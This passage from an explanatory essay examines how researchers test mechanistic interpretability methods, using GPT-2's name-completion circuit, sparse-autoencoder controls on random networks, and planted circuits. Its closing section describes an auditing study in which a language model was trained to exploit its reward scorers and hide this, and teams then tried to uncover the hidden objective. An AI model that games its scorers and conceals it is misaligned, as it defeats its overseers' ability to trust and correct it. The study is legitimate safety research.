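A bound of 95 per cent proves that the network answers at least 95 per cent of all possible inputs correctly, but not that it follows the steps in the explanation. A short proof makes it more plausible that the network follows those steps, because the proof works only if the real network stays close to the idealised one. But another explanation might support an equally short and tight proof, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such methods certify behaviour without singling out one true circuit.

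A low bound is even harder to interpret, because it depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof as well as on the explanation. Cosets are a real feature of the rearrangement networks, but the proof based on them guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues admit that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned the coset explanation into a proof. In the networks that pick the largest number, leaving one mathematical technique out of the proof halved the guarantee, although the networks themselves had not changed.

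The proofs must also assume that the errors from all the unexplained parts of a network combine in the worst possible way. In ordinary use these small errors mostly cancel, but in a proof they add up from one component to the next, and in a larger network the total can soon become too large for the guarantee to be useful. Researchers have also had to write the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes an attempt to derive them from a crosscoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activations down into simpler features, but the work has not yet produced a complete proof.

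### One network or all of them

Nanda and colleagues settled the claim that their network uses five frequencies to produce its answers. They found the waves in the weights, traced them to the scores, and showed that the network works with almost nothing else and fails without them. The more specific claim that the network is a Clock remains unsettled, because most of their tests did not distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, and later work on similar networks suggests a first step more like the Pizza's.

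Claims about a whole design need evidence from many networks. Several groups have found that small networks learn to add using waves of only a few frequencies. They found this with different moduli, depths and kinds of attention, so the result is well supported, but it isn't universal even for this task. McCracken and colleagues confirmed that one-layer networks without a learned table for representing the numbers use every possible frequency, and they do not know why adding such a table reduces the number of frequencies so much.

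The claim about networks in general is still a conjecture. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves and identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives a proof that training leads to wave-like representations, but only for two-layer networks trained on every pair, so they never face an unseen one. McCracken and colleagues expect some form of their template to hold for all groups, but they have considered only two extremes, modular addition and rearrangements.

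Wu and colleagues' 100 networks show the risk of generalising from one example. The networks had the same design, learned the same task and differed only in their random starting weights, yet the best available explanation fitted little more than half of them. Researchers who had studied only one of the networks it fitted would have had no reason to suspect that it would not fit many of the others.

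## A circuit for completing names in GPT-2

Researchers can test a small modular-addition network on every possible input, but they can test a language model on only a sample. They therefore usually choose one narrow task for the language model and generate many prompts for it. The task they have studied most is *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary".

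Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed a circuit for this task. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the *logit difference*, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score that a network gives each possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 gave the right name the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time.

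### How the heads pass information

A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out this method. "S" in the table stands for the subject, here John.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about each word to the next position |
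| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy a name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they draw on |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names if the name movers are removed |

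The researchers worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output along only one route. They ran GPT-2 on a prompt with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and substituted it only on the direct route to the final scores. For three heads, the logit difference fell sharply. These heads attended mostly to the right name, with an average attention of 0.59. They also copied the names they attended to. When the researchers passed a name through the weights of one of these heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

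Wang and colleagues then asked why the name movers draw on "Mary" and not "John". Patching the routes into the name movers led them to four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads. At the end of the sentence, these heads draw on the second "John" and pass on two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The position has the larger effect. Altering the position signal in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping the positions produced less than 8 per cent of that drop. In the example, then, the signal is closer to "avoid the second name" than to "avoid John".

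### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that had three unrelated names in the same template. The average preserves the information that a name should come next, but not which name. They then applied three tests. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) that of the circuit.

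The first test is faithfulness, which requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so

F(C)/F(M) = (3.56 − 0.46)/3.56 = 3.10/3.56 = 0.87

The circuit therefore recovers 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. If a model has two separate circuits for the same task and either is enough, each one alone is perfectly faithful. *Completeness* is meant to catch this. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after the same heads are removed from both, so for every set K of heads in the circuit,

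|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The 26 heads form about 67 million sets, so the researchers could try only some of them. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. They then built up sets one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap, and reached a gap of 3.09. That is nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

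*Minimality* requires that, for each head, there is some set K such that removing both the head and K gives a different circuit performance than removing K alone. Every head passed, but the test was lenient because the researchers could choose a different K for each head and counted a change of 1 per cent of the model's logit difference as enough.

They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative heads. Its gap was only 0.1, so it recovered about 97 per cent of the logit difference with half as many heads. It was the better circuit by faithfulness alone, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was less complete. The step-by-step search, however, found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

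### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated their path patching on the damaged model and found other heads now contributing directly to the answer. They called the eight strongest backup name movers, though only four closely resembled the ordinary name movers, and two copied both names equally. Someone who had started with the removal experiment might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

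This makes an ablation hard to interpret, because it measures what a head contributed minus whatever the rest of the network makes up. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because other components make up the remaining 0.3.

Along with the backup heads, negative name movers contribute to this compensation. They normally lower the score of the name they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that they attend less to that name once the name movers are removed, and so suppress it less, which partly explains why the correct name's score recovers.

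*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how easily backup heads can be missed. It ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and scored each ranking on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 puts all eight backup heads at the top. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model scored 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed scored 0.94. The second method works well if the investigator already knows the name movers, but otherwise there are nearly half a million sets of three heads to try.

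The word "backup" may be misleading. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) varied the strength of the intervention on two name movers, from a quarter of a full swap to four times a full swap, instead of only switching them off. It argues that the heads that seem to repair the damage were already acting as counterweights in the intact network. If so, these heads do compensate for the damage, but they don't switch on in response to it.

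### A score that depends on the ablation

The 87 per cent figure also depends on how the researchers ran the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the test method.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, clearly so only for whole heads |
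| Ignore which word positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts when computing replacement values | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The first change poses a particular problem. The proposed circuit specifies connections and word positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the closest test of the claim. The median score in that test was well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit typically outperformed the model instead of reproducing its behaviour.

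The last change affects only the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100 per cent, but the separate percentages are 90 and 500, which average 295. Miller and colleagues found some prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, and they worried that the circuit matched the model only on average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced the extreme scores mainly to prompts like the second one, where the model itself shows little of the behaviour and the percentage therefore has a tiny denominator. This explains the most extreme scores, but the circuit's score still depends on the method used to measure it.

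Choosing an ablation is like estimating a background. Researchers decide what would have been there without the effect, and a defensible change to that decision can alter the result, as it did with E1A's estimate of punchthrough. E1A could measure punchthrough because a definite fraction of hadrons crossed its steel plate, but no measurement can show that an average, rather than zero, is the correct replacement for a head's output, because the two replacements test different claims. As Miller and colleagues point out, zeros also remove the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Averages leave that information in place, so the circuit only has to pick the name. Researchers can instead say which claim they are testing, or show that a result holds under several ablations.

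### Testing the circuit against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- The circuit and the whole model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
- Once the circuit has been removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the whole model does.
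- Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

The name circuit failed all three tests. The tests are severe. For example, a circuit that fell short of the model on almost every prompt would fail the first, however small the shortfall. But they can be passed, as two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into networks passed every test. The name circuit's failure on the third test is more informative than the other two, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of its connections with little effect on its faithfulness.

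Shi and colleagues also compared the circuit with random ones. It reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, which is strong evidence that it is specific to the task. Removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But when they used activations from altered prompts as replacements, removing the circuit did even more damage than removing the entire network. This odd result disappeared when they used zeros instead, so the measured damage also depends on the ablation method.

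### What happened on other prompts

If GPT-2 finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 then ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. This control greatly strengthened the test by showing that the added length did not cause the errors. Yet GPT-2 still ranked the right name higher on most of the prompts that repeated both names, where the three-step method would have discarded both and had no name left to output.

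In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit itself on similar prompts, 200 of each kind.

| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did far better than the model on prompts the circuit should not have been able to solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a route through the duplicate-token heads to the end of the sentence. Running the circuit alone means replacing everything else with averages, which gives away the answer by hiding the fact that "Mary" is repeated too. The original prompts repeat only one name, so they could not have revealed this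 problem.

The researchers then repeated the circuit search on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 extra connections for the second "Mary" and 10 more for the third. These circuits had faithfulness scores a little below 0.8. The heads therefore keep their roles on prompts other than those first used to find them, but the model's method is more complicated than the three steps. The S-inhibition heads receive information about both repeated names, and one previous-token head tends to favour whichever name came first.

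Other methods and models give similar results. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) broke activations down into simpler features and found close agreement with the head-level circuit, but also some differences between prompts that begin with "Mary and John" and those that begin with "John and Mary". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) replicated the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium with minor differences. It also found that part of the circuit has the more general function of copying an item from a list of options, so "name mover" is probably too narrow a label.

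### Whether a second search finds the same circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Researchers now mostly use programs that score every connection in a network and keep those with the highest scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated the resulting circuit as an estimate and measured how much it varied. They redrew the data 100 times, reworded prompts, added noise of different strengths and changed the programs' settings. They tested three tasks, including the naming task, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Nearly every change produced substantially different circuits. Approximate scoring explained only part of this variation, because a connection's exact effect on the naming task also varied widely from prompt to prompt.

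Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. Wu, Tonin and Cevher separated two causes of low overlap, new prompts and new templates. When they drew new prompts from the same templates, a better scoring formula made the circuits at least as stable as before, and often more stable. Changing the template was a harder problem. On a task about matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Circuits for the naming task also depended on the template. The researchers doubt that anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

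This seems to conflict with Nainani and colleagues, who found the same heads on every kind of prompt. But they compared averages over many prompts and started from roles they already understood, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher ranked all the connections separately for each prompt. The same few heads could play the same roles while many weaker connections change rank from one prompt to the next. Nobody has shown that this fully explains the difference.

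High stability would not prove a circuit right either. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits for two behaviours in Gemma-2-2B, using two different draws of examples for each. The circuits from the two draws had an overlap of about 0.58 for one behaviour and 0.77 for the other, yet steering the model with either circuit changed its behaviour by nearly the same amount, because the method averages over the circuit's features and hardly depends on which connections it contains. *Certified Circuits* (2026) ran a more cautious procedure 40 times on image-recognition networks and got overlaps above 0.95 even for the least stable image classes. This deals with random error, but a systematic error in the choice of ablation or prompts would shift all 40 runs together.

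### A patch that opens an unused route

Patching can mislead in a way that repeating the experiment would not reveal. Researchers often look for the quantity within a component that carries a piece of information, such as the position of the repeated name, by patching along one *direction* (a weighted combination of activations) and leaving everything else unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer as expected through a pathway the network does not normally use.

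Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and then calculates

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third activation. An input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first along the direction that weights the first two activations equally. Their sum is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first activation is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, since it is zero for every input, but the patch makes them appear to carry the number.

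Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to change the model's answer, to look for the position signal in two places. One was a layer of simple units that Wang and colleagues had not found important. This layer has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its directions affect nothing. The other was the *residual stream*, the running total to which every head and layer adds its output. In the table, a fall of 100 per cent means that the model rates the two names equally likely.

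| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the layer supplied the position signal, replacing all of it should have worked at least roughly as well as replacing one direction. Instead, it slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which contained no information about names.

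Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who included developers of distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument uses Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, where the third activation is obviously the right answer. If you remove the disconnected part of its direction, the patch keeps only 20 per cent of its effect and moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so Makelov and colleagues' test would label the right answer an illusion.

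That calculation leaves the direction shortened, but Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling it to that length restores the patch's full effect. The same patch along the misleading direction also has its full effect after rescaling, because only one direction can affect the output of a network that has a single output. So Wu, Geiger and colleagues are right that the test can't distinguish a true direction from a misleading one in the toy network, though their figure of 20 per cent depends on the scaling. The test did distinguish them in GPT-2, where the layer outputs 768 numbers.

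Their second objection is that flipping only 4.2 per cent of answers amounts to finding nothing, so the result could not have misled anyone. They add that a large percentage fall in logit difference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. That warning is fair, but GPT-2's average logit difference here was about 3.5. A fall of 46.7 per cent from there cuts the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a substantial change for one direction in one layer. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed which facts the model recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reply that a direction trained on a single pair of facts will of course produce the answer it was trained to produce. This is a stronger criticism, since such a direction might not work for any other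 fact.

The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than about what to call the results. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search for the position signal and got almost the same results as before. They flipped about 70 per cent of answers by patching the residual stream after layer 8, and 4 per cent by patching the layer of simple units. The remaining objection is that a successful patch along a trained direction does not show that the network normally uses that direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and constructed cases where this opens hidden routes that seem to confirm a hypothesis. It is still unclear how often this misleads people in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds artificial routes to real models so that researchers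 can measure how well they detect the problem.

### Which parts of the claim have survived

The outline of the circuit is the best-supported part of the explanation. Heads in the early and middle layers detect the repeated name, heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on its position, and later heads use that position to copy the other name. Path patching, trained directions and feature-level circuits each support at least part of this outline, and they have different weaknesses. The heads also kept their roles on prompts designed to break the explanation.

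The boundaries of the circuit are much less certain. The circuit leaves out parts of the network that can do the task and includes connections that it does not need. Even the main roles are more spread out than a diagram of 26 heads suggests. Wu, Geiger and colleagues could not flip answers by patching the position signal in any single head of layer 8, and patching the two heads that Wang and colleagues had singled out in that layer together flipped less than 20 per cent of answers. Wang and colleagues also left the layers of simple units in place throughout. Removing every such layer after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task, and the circuit does not explain what these layers contribute.

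The three-step method describes the original prompts well but fails as a general account, because GPT-2 often gets the answer right when both names are repeated. The 87 per cent figure is still correct for the test that produced it, but it depends on the ablation as well as the circuit.

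## Checking interpretability methods on networks with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly how GPT-2 completes names, so researchers who study it can't tell how often their methods are wrong. They can find out by testing the methods on networks where they already know the answer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism a method finds there is a false positive. Researchers can also plant known mechanisms in networks and count how often the method finds them.

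Physicists made the same two corrections. Gargamelle's associated events gave a measured background, and E1A allowed for the muons that its detector missed. Suppose a method reports 60 features in a trained network, and an average of 45 in networks of the same design with random weights. Suppose it also finds half of the features that researchers plant in test networks. If the trained network really has N features, then

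60 = 45 + N/2

and N is 30. The method has found 15 real features and missed another 15. The calculation doesn't show which of the 60 are real, and a reported feature picked at random has only a one in four chance. The estimate is also rough. If false findings occur independently, their number typically varies by about 7 from one network to the next, which shifts N by about 14.

### Why the random network may give the wrong background

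The subtraction assumes that the trained network produces as many false findings as the random ones. It may produce fewer, because a method that can report only a limited number of features has less room for false ones once it has found some real ones. It may also produce more, because training creates regularities that a random network lacks, such as components that cancel each other, and these can lead to false findings. N would be 10 if the trained network produced 55 false findings instead of 45, and 50 if it produced 35.

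A feature that a method reports in a random network is not necessarily false. The network still passes on information about its input, so its activations for "Paris" differ from those for "London". A method that reports a Paris feature there has found a real difference, though training did not produce it. A random network is therefore a suitable background for claims about what a network has learned, but not for claims about what information its activations contain.

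### Saliency maps and a dead salmon

Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a network's decision. In an early test of this kind in 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and showed that the maps could still look plausible. A map can trace a dog's outline, and so look sensible to a person, even if the network can't recognise dogs, because the outline is already in the photograph.

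*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from a similar embarrassment in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, much like physicists who look for three-sigma bumps on a thousand graphs.

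Méloux and colleagues propose running every method on a set of randomised networks as well as the trained one. With B random networks, the chance of a result at least this good without training is estimated as

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

Researchers have tested *probes*, simple classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's activations, by comparing them with probes on randomised networks. One set of probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. For labelling parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised versions.

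A third test concerned a claim that language models contain a map of the world. Méloux and colleagues used probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For comparison, they kept the model's *embeddings*, the table that turns each piece of text into numbers, and randomised only the layers after it. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers slightly improved it. By the final layers the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline, so the layers had learned something about geography. But most of the information the probes found was already in the embeddings, and anyone who compared the probes only with guessing would have wrongly attributed it to the layers.

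What the control tests therefore depends on what is randomised. Randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to split the first one's activations into simpler parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each set of activations x from a few of them:

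x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

For any input, nearly all the z values are zero. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature and hope it stands for one concept. A dictionary may contain tens of thousands of these candidates, so they usually have a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most. They then test how well a language model can use the description to predict what else activates the feature.

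Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One had the weights from before training. Another had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and the third was the same but kept the trained embeddings. They also ran the trained model on meaningless input, giving each word a new random set of numbers every time it occurred.

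They scored 100 features from each autoencoder on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for meaningless input were close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. In large models, nearly all of a good average score could therefore be background, meaning that the method would give a random network a similar score.

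Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained models from the random ones with another measurement, the entropy of each feature's activity, which shows how widely that activity spreads over different pieces of text. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, so most of the random models' features probably responded to only one word or a few.

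Defenders of sparse autoencoders gave much the same explanation in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Single-word features are the easiest to describe and predict, so they raise the average. One commenter noted that the appendix's examples from random networks were all single-word features, and that trained models also have features that random ones lack, such as one that tracks position in the text. The discussion also quotes a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights, in which many features responded to single words and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

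This is a good defence of sparse autoencoders but not of the score. Heap and colleagues claimed that a high average score fails to show that an autoencoder has learned something from a trained model, not that autoencoders learn nothing from one. The defenders' explanation supports that claim.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version they set the dictionary's directions at random and froze them. In another they did the same to the weights that determine when each feature activates. In the third they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The table gives their main comparisons for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

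| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations (share of variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results in the first and last rows are less damaging than they look, because they come from the version whose directions could move. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted autoencoder could still learn a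 lot.

With directions completely fixed, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58. The score for changing facts was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained autoencoder at the same settings. Those two tests detect learning. The single-feature test did not, since at one setting the fixed and trained directions both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. Some of the dictionary's 73,728 features will line up with almost any concept by luck, so picking the best one afterwards repeats the mistake from the salmon study.

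Even with fixed directions, the autoencoder isn't fully random, because it still learns when to use each one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

Autoencoders have done better in other controls. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on transformers that had learned to predict chess moves. The researchers knew the position on the board at every move, so they could check whether the autoencoders' features matched it. Autoencoders on the trained transformer scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, and those on a random one scored 0.01. Simple probes trained to detect each property of the board scored 0.98, so the autoencoders had found real information but missed some of it.

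The chess researchers needed a second control. At the first layer, where the network had computed little about the board, autoencoders still scored 0.52. Many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of a game, so a feature can match those positions without tracking the moves. When the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. Heap and colleagues caution that chess may be a poor guide to language, because useful chess concepts, unlike most words, need not be rare.

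The survey by Shi and colleagues also describes a test on GPT-2's name-completion task. Researchers edited a few features to see whether this would change the model's answer as intended. Dictionaries with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Tests of whether features give precise control over a particular behaviour therefore seem harder to pass by luck than tests of whether someone can describe the features.

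### Controls that changed what researchers could claim

Two studies from 2026 ran random controls on their own methods, with opposite results. *The Signs Were Always There* looks for features in the individual dimensions of a language model's activations, without an autoencoder, and repeats the search on untrained versions of three models.

| Model | Trained score | Random score | Features found in the random model |
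|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

A feature counted as found if it scored at least 0.75. With that threshold, the background was zero in two models and about 6 per cent in the third, too low to explain a large number of findings. But each figure comes from only one random network, so it doesn't show how much the background varies.

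*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to test whether fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples, changes a model's activations by more than they ordinarily vary between training runs. The change was about 16 standard deviations from what that variation would produce. The researchers then replaced the trained autoencoder with one that had random directions and got a result of about 17 standard deviations, on a slightly different measure. The change was real, but detecting it did not depend on the learned features. The researchers therefore withdrew any claim that the result was evidence about those features, and warned that the control could not show whether the features had been named correctly. They tried only one set of random directions.

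### Planting features

Tests on random networks don't measure how much a method misses, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder a dictionary of exactly 3,200 directions and set its expected number of active features to match the data. They counted a known direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some direction in the dictionary was above 0.8.

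When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted directions. One of the three recovered only 3 of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

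An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong parts. A detection rate measured in one setting also may not hold in another. TopK's rate fell by more than half when only the frequencies of the features changed, and nobody knows those frequencies in a real network.

Planted features can also expose a bad measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. Shi and colleagues report that one of the two failed a simple check. Chanin built a dictionary from 4,096 of the true directions, with exactly the right values, and the measure ranked it below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

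### Planting circuits

Tracr is a program that translates a short piece of code directly into the weights of a transformer. Whoever writes the code knows what every part of the resulting network does, but its weights can look quite different from those of a trained network. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of networks meant to avoid this problem. It has 85 transformers based on circuits from Tracr, and one based on a simplified version of the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2.

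To make these, researchers apply the same activation patching to an ordinary transformer and the known circuit, and train the transformer until its output changes as the circuit's does. The resulting weights come from training but carry out steps the researchers chose.

The name-completion network has 24 attention heads. Suppose its circuit used 8 of them, and a method picked out 10 heads, including 6 of those 8. The detection rate would be 75 per cent, and the method would have wrongly included 4 of the other 16 heads. Nobody can calculate either figure for GPT-2. A good result on the name-completion network would show that the method can find a circuit like Wang and colleagues', but not that GPT-2 contains one.

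The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) includes a network from InterpBench, but most of its models are ordinary language models, for which it has to rely on measures such as faithfulness. It found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than a model's ordinary units for locating the variables in a computation.

Testing a circuit for faithfulness can't replace knowing the correct answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The full mechanism uses both. But if you set everything outside a proposed circuit to zero, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit would rule out the correct answer, which is A and B together.

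Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the real network output 1, but a circuit containing only B would output 0, so that circuit is ruled out. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A. The useful interventions are obvious in this example, but finding them is the main difficulty in a large network, where backup components may matter only on certain inputs.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective, rather than a circuit, in a language model. They trained it to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights or training data.

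Three out of four teams succeeded, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Researchers also can't repeat the game with the same players once the players know the answer.

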